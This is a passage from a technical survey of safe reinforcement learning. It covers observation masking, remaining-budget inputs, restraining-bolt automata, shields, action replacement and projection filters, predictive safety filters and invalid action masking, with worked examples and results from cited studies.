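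A mask can make learning harder even if the agent can still choose the best action. Suppose the draw pile is empty and the agent observes a single card, 75, which fits one pile. If 75 is the last card, playing it brings a final reward of 98. If the mask has hidden 55, the same move brings 97. The critic receives the same twelve numbers either way, so if the two cases are equally common, the best it can learn is the average, 97.5. The correct move then has an advantage of +0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, although the agent made the same move. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) calls this kind of error aliasing bias and shows with a similar example that it can occur even when the observation is enough to choose the best action.

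Sometimes the agent needs the hidden information to choose the best action. Suppose the ascending piles show 60 and 80, the descending piles show 40 and 30, and the hand holds 25, 55 and 65. Card 55 fits nowhere, so the mask hides it. Playing 65 on 60 and playing 25 on 30 look equally good, as each moves a pile by 5. After 65 is played, the backwards trick allows 55 on top of it, which leaves the pile 5 lower than it started, but an agent that cannot see 55 has no reason to prefer 65.

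Aliasing shows up as different rewards for the same masked observation and action, but chance, such as a card draw, can also cause this. To tell the two apart, a builder can store the original observation beside the masked one and test whether the hidden values help predict the reward or the next observation. Statistical tests can also check for a loss of the Markov property, which holds when the current observation and action contain everything relevant to the next step. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) lists one such test, by Shi and colleagues from 2020.

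The policy can also come to depend on the altered input. An agent trained with the grid-world mask has only seen items that it still needs, so it can learn to collect every item in view. If the mask is then switched off or misses a duplicate, the agent may collect an item it no longer needs, which ends the episode. A mask can also hide an input that the agent needs. *Masked IRL* (2025) reports that setting inputs to zero makes a learned reward model very sensitive to mistakes in the mask, because a wrongly hidden input is lost completely. Its alternative keeps every input, adds random noise to the irrelevant ones during training and penalises the model if its output changes.

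### The remaining budget as an input

Adding information to the agent's observation can remove aliasing that was already present. Suppose a delivery robot may spend at most 20 seconds per trip in a busy corridor, and a shortcut through it takes 8 seconds. The robot may take the shortcut with 12 seconds of that allowance left, but must go around with 5 left. These cases look identical if the robot observes only its position, so adding the remaining allowance to its observation lets it tell them apart.

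Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget to the observation. The budget $z$ starts at the limit $d$ and falls by the safety cost $l$ of each step:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l(s_t, a_t)}{\gamma_l}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

The discount factor $\gamma_l$ was 1 in the experiments, so updating the remaining budget $z$ is plain subtraction. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, so the agent can take more risk when more of the budget remains. Once $z$ falls below zero, a fixed penalty $n$ replaces the normal reward. All of this fits in a wrapper around the environment, without changes to the learning algorithm.

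With an infinite penalty, an optimal policy with finite cost stays within the budget with probability one. Training requires a finite penalty, so this guarantee no longer holds. In tests with a double pendulum, raising the penalty $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of extreme episodes, but some returned at values of 10,000 and above, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

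They also removed each part in turn. Without the penalty, the agent behaved much like one with no constraint. Without the budget input, the double-pendulum agent became too cautious, leaving much of the budget unused and doing the task far worse. Removing the input did little harm on a single pendulum, because every test episode began in almost the same position and so had about the same budget left at any given moment. The input matters most when episodes that reach the same state have used different amounts of the budget.

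In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) tested the agent's input separately from its objective. Their simulated car drives to goals and incurs costs on the way, with a cost budget of 25 per episode.

| Budget in the observation | What the objective limits | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
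| Yes | Average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Yes | Cost above the budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Yes, with random starting budgets | Cost above the budget | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

The budget input alone did not reduce the number of episodes over budget. An average limit lets episodes under budget offset those over it, so the agent has little reason to react when one episode's budget runs low. Violations became rare only when the objective counted the excess in each episode. The experiment did not test this stricter objective without the budget input, so it does not show how much of the improvement depended on combining them. A builder can check whether an agent uses the input by changing the starting budget and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

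Moghimi and Ávila Pires also found that an undiscounted budget works much better than a discounted one. With $\gamma_l = 0.99$, dividing by $\gamma_l$ at every step makes a cost from 100 steps ago count 2.7 times as much as a new one. The input then covers a wider range of values and no longer matches the limit the builder set.

The recoverable region also depends on the remaining budget. With 12 seconds left, the delivery robot can recover from places in the corridor where it could not recover with 2. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore defines a separate safe set for each remaining budget, for agents that learn from recorded data.

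### Memory for rules about history

Some rules depend on which events have happened, so a running total is not enough. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that serves guests at a party. Every guest should get exactly one drink and one snack, and minors should get no alcohol. The robot observes its own position and the positions of the people and items, but does not remember who has received what.

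Their solution, the restraining bolt, is named after a *Star Wars* device that limits what a droid can do. The builder writes the rule in temporal logic, and an algorithm turns it into an automaton, a set of states and the transitions between them. Leaving alcohol aside, the automaton for one guest needs five states: nothing served, drink served, snack served, both served and rule broken. The first drink moves it from "nothing served" to "drink served", and a second drink moves it to "rule broken". After each step, the bolt adds the automaton's current state $q$ to the observation and gives an extra reward if the rule is satisfied. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, q)$ can then learn to bring a snack to a guest who already has a drink.

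The bolt has its own sensors and passes the robot only $q$, not the guests' ages or identities. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the robot can still learn an optimal policy. Their proof assumes that, once $s$ and $q$ are known, the features only the bolt can sense don't help predict the next step. This is reasonable if guests keep their seats, because the robot can learn which seat belongs to a minor. If guests move around, an adult and a minor can look identical to the robot, and it can be sure of obeying only by serving alcohol to neither.

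In a simulated party with two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule after about a minute of simulation. In the video game *Breakout*, two agents with different abilities used the same bolt to learn to clear the bricks from left to right. The researchers set the time limits long enough for the agents to learn a compliant policy, so the results show that agents can learn such rules but not that they learn them quickly. De Giacomo and colleagues state that the bolt does not guarantee compliance, even after training.

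Later work has changed how the bolt rewards the agent. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. Their method required finding the size of each penalty by trial and error and retraining the agent whenever the rules changed. Their 2025 paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, addresses these problems by treating each rule as a separate objective.

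Automata also work for larger control problems, but the results depend heavily on the rest of the method. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) adds the automaton's state and the current goals to the observation. In one of its tasks, a region is forbidden only until the robot reaches its first goal, so whether a position is allowed depends on the robot's progress. The method succeeded in 97.5 per cent of test episodes with a simulated quadcopter, 87.5 per cent with a four-legged robot and 60 per cent with a simple moving point. The last figure is an average over three training runs that always succeeded and two that never did. Two older methods that also use automata succeeded in at most 2.5 per cent of episodes.

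Memory lets an agent learn a rule about history, but most of the success of Manganaris and colleagues' method depended on how it used that memory. The older methods discourage violations by ending the episode or subtracting 1,000 points. Manganaris and colleagues instead train a second network to estimate the lowest safety margin that will follow each action, and the agent chooses only among actions whose estimate is high enough. When they replaced this estimate with a sum of future costs, average success on the tasks with safety rules fell from 75.4 to 4.6 per cent. Knowing the goals also let the agent learn from failed attempts, and without this learning, success across the tasks fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent.

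### Freedom, reliability and sample efficiency

Changing the observation still lets the agent try every action, including the forbidden ones. However, hiding something narrows what the agent deliberately explores, because it has no reason to investigate what looks like a wall. If the mask hides something useful by mistake, the agent may never discover its value.

The main weakness of this approach is reliability, because nothing checks an action before the environment receives it. Sootla and colleagues say their method does not prevent violations during training, and a few episodes of a harder navigation task still went over budget after training. A builder who needs a hard guarantee has to add a filter or an action mask. The extra inputs are still useful in that case, because the agent can use them to learn why the same action is allowed at one moment and blocked at another.

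Hiding inputs can improve sample efficiency by sparing the network a comparison that it would otherwise have to learn, as in the grid world. Adding inputs can reduce it by giving the network more situations to learn, since the right action in one place may differ with each budget or automaton state. The party automaton has four unbroken states for one guest, 16 for two and about a million for ten. A budget input can offset some of this extra training. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained one agent on random starting budgets and tested it on four different limits, whereas the agents with fixed budgets needed a separate training run for each.

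Sootla and colleagues suggested that a learner could also save samples by using the budget's known formula. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, prove that this works for problems with a finite number of states and known costs. Their algorithm adds the running total of violations to the state but estimates only how the original environment behaves. Over $T$ steps, both the lost reward and the total violation grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so their averages per step shrink towards zero. The violation bound holds with high probability and covers the training period, but good steps can offset bad ones in the total, so individual steps can still violate the constraint.

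## Replacing or correcting an action after the agent has chosen it

A filter can guarantee that no forbidden action reaches the environment. Other integration points that need no access to the agent's internals, such as changing the observation, cannot give this guarantee. The builder can design the filter to replace a forbidden action with a random allowed one, switch to a fail-safe controller, or send the allowed action nearest to the agent's choice.

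### Shielding

The idea of a shield, a component that enforces a formal rule on a running system, dates from 2015. Alshiekh and colleagues brought it into reinforcement learning two years later. One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent has to learn to save heating energy within these limits.

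The method turns the rule into a game between two players, the environment, which picks the flows, and an opponent, which picks the valve setting. A state is winning if some strategy for the valve obeys the rule from then on, whatever the flows, so the winning states are the recoverable region of the model. The tank's game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and, in the model, anything over 99 litres is too full. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

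If the agent's choice could lead out of the winning states, the shield replaces it with a fixed allowed action. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first allowed one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the agent found the best path when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections, but it settled on a worse path when it submitted one action per step or was penalized for corrections.

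Shielding sped up learning in most of these tests. A simulated car with a shield learned faster to drive round a block and never crashed, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, where the agent steers a submarine, the shield enforced two rules about surfacing without changing the agent's performance.

If a shield has memory, the agent needs to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, unless the current observation already determines which actions are allowed. The tank's shield, for example, tracks when the valve last switched, because whether the valve may switch again depends on it. The proof that learning still converges assumes that the agent observes this state, just as an agent with a restraining bolt observes the automaton's state.

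### Replacement by a random action or a fail-safe controller

Krasowski and colleagues write replacement as

$$\tilde{a} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s, a) = 1, \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the agent's choice, $\tilde{a}$ the executed action and $\varphi$ the safety function. The replacement function $\psi$ depends only on the state, so the substitute has no connection with what the agent was trying to do.

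For random replacement, the filter finds the set of verified actions, $\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s) = \{a : \varphi(s, a) = 1\}$, then draws one of them with equal probability. In the card game, the filter checks all 32 pairings and draws one of the legal moves. Like any filter's corrections, these probabilities must stay fixed during training. With continuous actions, such as velocities, the filter cannot test every action and needs a geometric description of the verified set.

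In fail-safe replacement, $\psi(s)$ is the output of a fallback controller, such as full braking, that the builder has already verified. The filter checks only the agent's chosen action and uses the fallback if that action fails the check. This may be the only feasible kind of replacement when there is too little time to compute the whole set of allowed actions. Krasowski and colleagues cite a power-system comparison by Ceusters and colleagues in which random and fail-safe replacement both beat an unfiltered agent early in training, and fail-safe replacement did better than random.

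Replacement and correction can be combined. A filter by Shao and colleagues draws several random actions near the agent's choice and executes the closest one that passes the check. It uses the fail-safe action only if none passes. This takes more checks per step but stays closer to the action the agent chose.

### Projection

Projection sends the allowed action nearest to the agent's choice. For a robot that sets its own velocity $v$, a barrier function $h$ turns this into

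$$\tilde{v} = \arg\min_{\hat{v}} \|\hat{v} - v\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot \hat{v} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\nabla h$ is the direction in which $h$ increases fastest. With a single constraint, the answer has a closed form:

$$\tilde{v} = v + \frac{\max(0,\ -\alpha h - \nabla h \cdot v)}{\|\nabla h\|^2}\, \nabla h.$$

If the proposed velocity satisfies the constraint, the maximum is zero and the filter leaves the velocity unchanged. Otherwise the filter adds just enough velocity away from the obstacle to satisfy the constraint. Yang and colleagues use a closed-form solution so that the training program doesn't have to run an optimisation at every step.

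Suppose a wall is 0.5 m to the robot's left and $\alpha = 2$. Then $h = 0.5$, $\nabla h = (1, 0)$, and the robot may approach the wall at no more than $\alpha h = 1$ m/s. The agent proposes $(-3, 2)$, which means 3 m/s towards the wall and 2 m/s along it. The maximum in the formula is $-1 + 3 = 2$, so

$$\tilde{v} = (-3, 2) + 2 \cdot (1, 0) = (-1, 2).$$

The filter cuts the approach speed to 1 m/s and leaves the motion along the wall unchanged. A fail-safe stop would give $(0, 0)$, which also removes the harmless motion along the wall. If the goal lies further along the wall, the robot moves toward it under projection but not under the stop.

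The nearest allowed action is not always the best replacement, because it lies on the boundary of what the constraint allows and leaves no margin if the model is wrong. Fisac and colleagues, whom Krasowski and colleagues cite, argue that in uncertain real environments it works better to replace an unsafe action with the one that moves the system furthest from danger. Which action is nearest also depends on the units. If an action combines a steering angle in degrees with an acceleration in m/s², the builder has to decide how many degrees count as much as 1 m/s².

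### What the agent gets to try

All three methods leave allowed actions alone, but they change how often the environment receives each one. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy proposes a forbidden action. Random replacement spreads this probability evenly, so for each allowed action the probability (or the density, if actions are continuous) becomes

$$\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{p}{|\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)|},$$

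where $|\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)|$ is the size of the allowed set. A fail-safe puts all of $p$ on a single action. Projection puts it on the boundary of the allowed set.

In the earlier example of the robot near the wall, an untrained policy might propose speeds spread evenly between 3 m/s towards the wall and 3 m/s away from it. Speeds above 1 m/s towards the wall are forbidden, so the filter would override a third of the proposals.

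| Method | Result for the proposal (−3, 2) | Motion relative to the wall over many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Any allowed velocity, such as (0.5, −1) | Spread evenly over all allowed speeds |
| Fail-safe stop | (0, 0) | One third of steps at exactly 0 m/s |
| Projection | (−1, 2) | One third of steps at exactly 1 m/s towards the wall |

Random replacement gives the agent the broadest experience, which is useful early in training, but it becomes a drawback if the policy keeps proposing forbidden actions. An agent whose policy favours driving fast towards a goal behind the wall may have 90 per cent of its actions replaced, and so move at random on those steps. Under projection, the same agent would approach steadily at the highest allowed speed.

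Projection has the opposite weakness because it produces much more data from the boundary than from the interior, so an agent whose best action is moderate may take longer to find it. It also maps many different proposed actions to the same action, a problem known as action aliasing. A fail-safe can produce the narrowest data, since every override yields data about the same manoeuvre.

These effects depend on the override rate. Once the policy rarely proposes forbidden actions, $p$ is close to zero and the three methods give almost the same distribution.

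### Predictive filters

A barrier function has to be available before training. A predictive filter replaces it with a plan that the filter computes at every step:

$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{a_0}\ & \text{dist}(a, a_0) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & s_{l+1} = g(s_l, a_l), \quad s_0 = s, \\
& s_1, \dots, s_{L-1} \text{ permitted}, \quad s_L \in \mathbb{M}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $g$ is the model of the environment, $L$ is the number of steps in the plan, and $\mathbb{M}$ is a set of states in which a known controller can safely keep the system. The filter plans a sequence $a_0, \dots, a_{L-1}$, but it minimizes only the distance between $a_0$ and the agent's choice, and it executes only $a_0$.

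*Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) used such a filter to train a simulated car to drift round a bend. The agent proposes how sharply the car should turn, and the filter plans ten steps ahead to keep the car within 1.5 m of its path. The filter also penalises changes of curvature within the plan, so it can alter an already safe proposal to steer more smoothly.

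The filter changed the agent's proposals heavily early in training and only slightly later on. The agent with the filter learned in fewer episodes and ended with a mean sideways error 26 per cent below that of the agent without it. But in early episodes the car still drifted 5 m off course, at which point the program stopped the run. The filter's model treats speed, sideslip and turning rate as constant over the plan, a simplification that probably fails when an untrained agent is driving. The experiment is good evidence that filtering helps learning, but this filter gave no hard guarantee.

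### When the optimisation has no solution

Replacement can always supply an action if a verified one exists, but projection can have no solution, either because the constraints conflict or because the system is already outside the region the filter can handle. Suppose two obstacles close in on the robot from the left and the right at 2 m/s each, both are 0.5 m away, and $\alpha = 2$. The barrier for the left obstacle requires the robot to move right at 1 m/s or more, while the one for the right obstacle requires it to move left at 1 m/s or more, so no velocity satisfies both.

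When a predictive filter's optimisation problem has no solution, the filter can continue with its previous plan. It can also let the optimiser violate the constraint and penalise the violation. For example, the limit $x \le 0.95$ becomes $x \le 0.95 + \xi$ with $\xi \ge 0$, and the objective gains a penalty that grows with the slack variable $\xi$. The problem then has a solution at every step, but the constraint is soft, so the filter no longer guarantees $x \le 0.95$.

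In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the space it was allowed to use. With slack variables in the safety filter, the drone broke a constraint on 0.22 per cent of training steps, compared with 82.8 per cent without a filter or any penalty. After training, the filtered drone committed no violations in the tests.

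The figures were worse in a second simulation that also reproduced the drone's flight software and added noise. There the filtered agents broke constraints on 2.7 to 11.9 per cent of training steps, depending on how heavily the reward penalised corrections, against 47.7 per cent for the unfiltered agent without a penalty. The filter's model was also less accurate. Its largest measured error was 0.127, but the researchers set the filter's error bound at 0.052 because of outliers. A smaller bound lets the drone fly closer to the limits, but the filter then doesn't allow for the largest errors.

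Many infeasible problems come from starting states outside the recoverable region. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore drew random starting states until they found one where the filter could solve its problem. This sped up learning and improved the final return.

### What filtering costs in computing time

The closed-form projection above needs a few multiplications. Enforcing several constraints at once generally requires a solver. With a linear model and straight-line distance, the problem is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. A predictive filter takes the most computation because it plans many steps ahead each time.

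In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' first simulation, a training step took 2.3 ms without a filter and 11.6 ms with one, about five times as long. The filtered agents needed a tenth as many steps as the unfiltered ones to reach 80 per cent of their final return, and 40 per cent as many to pass a return of 200. Because each step took longer, they needed about half the computing time to reach the 80 per cent mark but twice the time to pass 200. The filtered agents also started every episode from a recoverable state, so the filter alone does not account for the whole reduction in steps.

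The overhead matters less when the simulator is slow. With the drone's flight software in the simulation, a step took 14.4 ms without the filter and 16.4 ms with it, though this filter was also simpler, with a linear model and a plan of ten steps instead of twenty. Training Zhou and colleagues' car took 16 hours 43 minutes without the filter and 19 hours 15 minutes with it, an increase of 15 per cent. On a physical robot, where each step takes real time and each crash costs money, saving steps usually matters far more than saving computation.

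### Why a filter need not lower the final return

A filter keeps the agent away from some states, so it might seem bound to cost performance. Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that this is not so if the filter is least restrictive and stays in place. Write $F(s, a)$ for the action that the filter sends when the agent proposes $a$. The filter is least restrictive if, in every state of the recoverable region,

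- $F(s, a)$ is in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for every proposal $a$;
- $F(s, a) = a$ whenever $a$ is already in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$.

The theorem compares a constrained learning problem, in which the agent must choose only safe actions, with a filtered one, in which it may propose any action and the environment receives the filtered action $F(s, a)$. Oh and colleagues prove that training in the filtered problem never leaves the recoverable region and that the usual convergence guarantees still hold. If the resulting policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered problem, then the policy and filter together achieve a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's in the constrained problem.

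The proof rests on the equation for the best achievable value. In the filtered problem it is

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \left\{ r(s, F(s, a)) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \right\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $F(s, a)$. As $a$ runs through all possible proposals, $F(s, a)$ runs through the safe actions and nothing else. It never leaves them, because of the first property, and it reaches every one of them, because a safe proposal passes unchanged. The equation is therefore the same as

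$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \left\{ r(s, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] \right\},$$

which is the equation for the constrained problem. With $\gamma$ below 1 and bounded rewards, it has only one bounded solution, so the best values are equal. The trained policy also earns the same return in both settings, since the environment receives the same actions.

Suppose braking leads to a return of 4, coasting leads to a return of 7, and accelerating is unsafe. If the filter replaces accelerating with braking, the agent gets a return of 4 for proposing to brake, 7 for coasting and 4 for accelerating. If the filter replaces accelerating with coasting, proposing to accelerate also returns 7. The best return is 7 either way, but in the second case the agent may learn to propose accelerating every time, which is harmless while the filter is in place but unsafe if someone removes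 it.

The choice of substitute affects how quickly the agent finds the best achievable return, but not what that return is. The theorem covers filters that always give the same output for the same proposed action, such as a projection or a fail-safe. The argument also extends to random replacement, because the average value of the safe actions cannot exceed the value of the best one. Oh and colleagues do not determine how the choice affects the speed of learning.

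Several conditions have to hold. Every episode must start in the recoverable region, and the rewards must be bounded. The environment, the rewards and the filter must not change over time, which rules out a filter that is still learning. The algorithm must also explore enough to converge in the filtered problem, but convergence proofs mostly cover simpler learners than deep networks. The comparison is with the best safe policy, so a policy free to break the rule might earn more.

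### What fails when the filter is approximate

A filter that is too strict loses the second property. If it wrongly rejects coasting in the example above, the agent can only brake, and the best return falls from 7 to 4. The first property fails if the filter is too permissive, and training is then no longer guaranteed to be safe.

Barrier functions are usually conservative, because they slow the agent earlier than necessary. If the task rewards speed near walls, this can lower the final return. Smoothing terms like the one in Zhou and colleagues' filter have the same effect when they change a safe action.

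The theorem does not bound the loss from such errors. A filter that is almost least restrictive may barely reduce performance, or it may block the one narrow passage to the goal, and the builder can find out which only by experiment.

### The test in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks with safety constraints, using the wheeled robot and the two filters described earlier. In the Goal task, the robot must drive to a fixed target without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

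Both filters use fail-safe replacement. The value-based filter relies only on the learned safety estimate, while the rollout-based filter simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback and requires the robot to nearly stop.

The researchers trained the filtered agents with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. One comparison agent used SAC without a filter, in episodes that ended at the first violation. Another used constrained policy optimization (CPO), which maximises reward while limiting the average safety cost. They ran each method five times per task, with 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

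| Method | Violations in training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | None | Nearly the same as with the other filter | Highest, and reached fastest |
| SAC with value-based filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | Nearly the same as with the other filter | Below the rollout-based filter |
| SAC without a filter | Most on Circle, second most on Goal | No higher than with a filter | Below the rollout-based filter |
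| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower; caught up with longer training | Very low; with longer training, close to unfiltered SAC |

The results fit the theorem because filtering did not reduce the return on either task. They do not confirm it exactly, since nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks. The filters were also approximate, and the rollout-based one may have rejected some safe actions because its fallback was imperfect.

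A filter may speed up learning when an unfiltered agent would crash often, which would explain the difference between the tasks. The Circle reward encourages high speed close to a wall, so an unfiltered agent crashes often and loses the rest of the episode. On Goal, the direct route is often clear, so the filter has fewer crashes to prevent. Oh and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation but did not test it separately.

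The step counts leave out the steps used to prepare the filter. Its safety network trained for 2 million steps, 20 times the budget of the Goal task, and the researchers chose the value-based filter's threshold by trying several on each task. The count of zero violations also covers only the task policy's training. A builder can spread the work of preparing the filter over many tasks by reusing it, as long as the robot and the definition of failure stay the same.

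### A robot trained inside its filter

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, applied the same method to four-legged robots that compete with each other. Two robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 m by 3 m field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Each robot has 12 leg joints to control, and its policy receives an observation of 62 numbers.

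The filter combines projection with a fail-safe. Before task training, a neural network learned to classify which actions are safe against an opponent that tries to cause a failure, and a fallback policy learned to survive such an opponent. During play, the filter takes a fixed number of small steps from the proposed action towards the nearest one that the network classifies as safe. If it doesn't reach one, it uses the fallback policy. This limits the time per decision and ensures that there is always an action to send.

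The reward did not penalize overrides, so the agent had reason to learn to avoid only those that affected the game. For example, the robot was more likely to lose if the filter slowed it down at the wrong moment.

Wu and colleagues compared this agent with four others that learned safety and the task together. They also tested each of those four with the filter added only after training. The table shows results averaged over matches between all the methods, in a version of the game where one robot attacks and the other defends.

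| Training method | Wins | Wins, filter added afterwards | Safe episodes | Safe episodes, filter added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the filter | 77.5% | – | 87.9% | – |
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed violation penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| CPO | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |

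Adding the filter after training made three of the four agents safer, but made three of them lose more often because they had learned to move in ways that the filter kept interrupting. In the symmetric game, adding it after training improved safety for all four and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. The agent trained with the filter won 76.5 per cent of those games, compared with 56.0 per cent for the next best agent.

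The simulated result is fairly solid because it draws on five training runs per method and thousands of games. The trials on a physical robot against a human are weaker evidence because they had only ten rounds per role. As an attacker, the filtered robot scored in seven rounds and stayed safe in eight, while the best of the other robots scored in five and stayed safe in six. CPO's defender stayed safe in all ten rounds but never stopped the human, because it avoided all close contact.

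Wu and colleagues extended Oh and colleagues' theorem to such games. With perfect filters on both sides, a policy at equilibrium in the filtered game cannot be exploited by any opponent that also plays safely. Their learned filter was imperfect, since the agent still broke a rule in about one game in ten, and they describe guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem. Their agent learned to work with the filter without an override penalty, but they did not train one inside the filter with the penalty, so the study does not show whether the penalty would have helped.

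## Removing forbidden actions before the agent chooses

With an action mask, the policy draws only from the allowed actions, so no action needs correcting afterwards. A correct mask gives the same hard guarantee as a correct filter. The mask also changes the probabilities the learning algorithm uses, which affects what the agent learns from each step.

### The mask formula

For discrete actions, the policy network gives each action $a$ a score $u_a(s)$, also called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The mask leaves the forbidden actions out of both parts:

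$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\, e^{u_a(s)}}{\sum_b \varphi(s,b)\, e^{u_b(s)}},$$

where the safety function $\varphi$ is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one. Suppose there are four actions and only the second and fourth are allowed.

| Action | Score | No mask | Mask | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (forbidden) | 2 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
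| Third (forbidden) | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

The second action is 2.7 times as likely as the fourth, both with and without the mask. The mask therefore keeps the agent's preferences among the allowed actions. Random replacement weakens these preferences because it divides the probability of the forbidden actions equally among the allowed ones.

Programs usually apply the mask by replacing each forbidden score with a large negative number, such as $-10^8$, as Huang and Ontañón (2020) describe in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. If every action is forbidden, however, all the scores become equal, and the softmax gives each forbidden action the same probability without raising an error. The program should check that at least one action is allowed and have a fallback if none is.

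### Why the masked gradient is a valid policy gradient

After an action with a positive advantage, a policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO changes the weights to raise the logarithm of that action's probability. The derivative of this logarithm is $1 - p$ for the score of the chosen action and $-p$ for every other score, where $p$ is the probability of the action concerned. If the agent took the second action in the example, the derivatives for the four scores are

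- without the mask: −0.58, 0.79, −0.13, −0.08;
- with the mask: 0, 0.27, 0, −0.27.

Huang and Ontañón proved that the policy gradient theorem still applies when a mask from outside the network removes actions. The theorem requires the action probabilities to be a differentiable function of the network's weights. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The computed gradient is therefore the exact gradient of the masked policy, which is also the policy that collected the data, so an on-policy learner avoids the mismatch that a filter can cause between the chosen and the executed action.

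The update has to use the same mask the agent used when it chose the action, so the training program must store the mask with each transition or recompute it. If the program compared an old masked probability of 0.73 with a new unmasked probability of 0.21, PPO's probability ratio would be 0.29 instead of 1 before any weights had changed.

Huang and Ontañón also tested a version that draws actions from the masked probabilities but calculates the update from the unmasked ones. The policy then changed far more with each update. On their largest map, agents trained this way needed 49 per cent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 per cent for correct masking. On the smallest map, however, the faulty version earned more reward, where its agents learned to fetch extra resources from the far side.

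*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out that training lowers the probability of an allowed action that turns out badly, but not of a forbidden one, because the derivative for a forbidden action is zero. The scores therefore don't come to reflect the rule, which matters if someone later removes the mask.

### What changes in Q-learning

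Deep Q-networks have no action probabilities to mask. They learn $Q(s, a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and normally choose the action with the highest value. Krasowski and colleagues describe three changes. When the agent explores, it draws at random from the allowed actions only. When it exploits what it has learned, it takes the best allowed action. And the target for the update takes its maximum over the actions allowed in the next state:

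$$r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,\varphi(s', a') = 1} Q(s', a').$$

Masking the target is easy to overlook because the target does not affect which action the agent takes now. Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the network's value estimates for the next state are 5 for the best allowed action and 9 for a forbidden one. The masked target is $1 + 0.9 \cdot 5 = 5.5$, while the unmasked target would be 9.1. The agent never takes the forbidden action, so no experience would correct the 9, and the error would spread to earlier states. The program therefore needs the mask for the next state as well as the current one.

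### Masks and penalties as invalid actions multiply

By 2020, systems that played the video games *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2* used masks, but their papers described the technique in only a few sentences. Huang and Ontañón compared masking with the common alternative of subtracting reward for each invalid action. They used μRTS, a simplified strategy game in which the agent earns 1 point when a worker harvests a resource and another when the worker returns it to base.

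The agent builds each action from eight choices, including which map cell holds the unit to command, what the unit should do and in which direction. Usually only two cells hold a unit it can command, so larger maps have more invalid actions. The researchers trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps on four map sizes, four times per setting, with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A return of 40 counted as solving the task.

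| Map | Chance of a usable unit at random | Return with mask | Training needed to solve the task with mask | Return with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 8.7% | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 2% | 40 | 11.1% | 0.5 |
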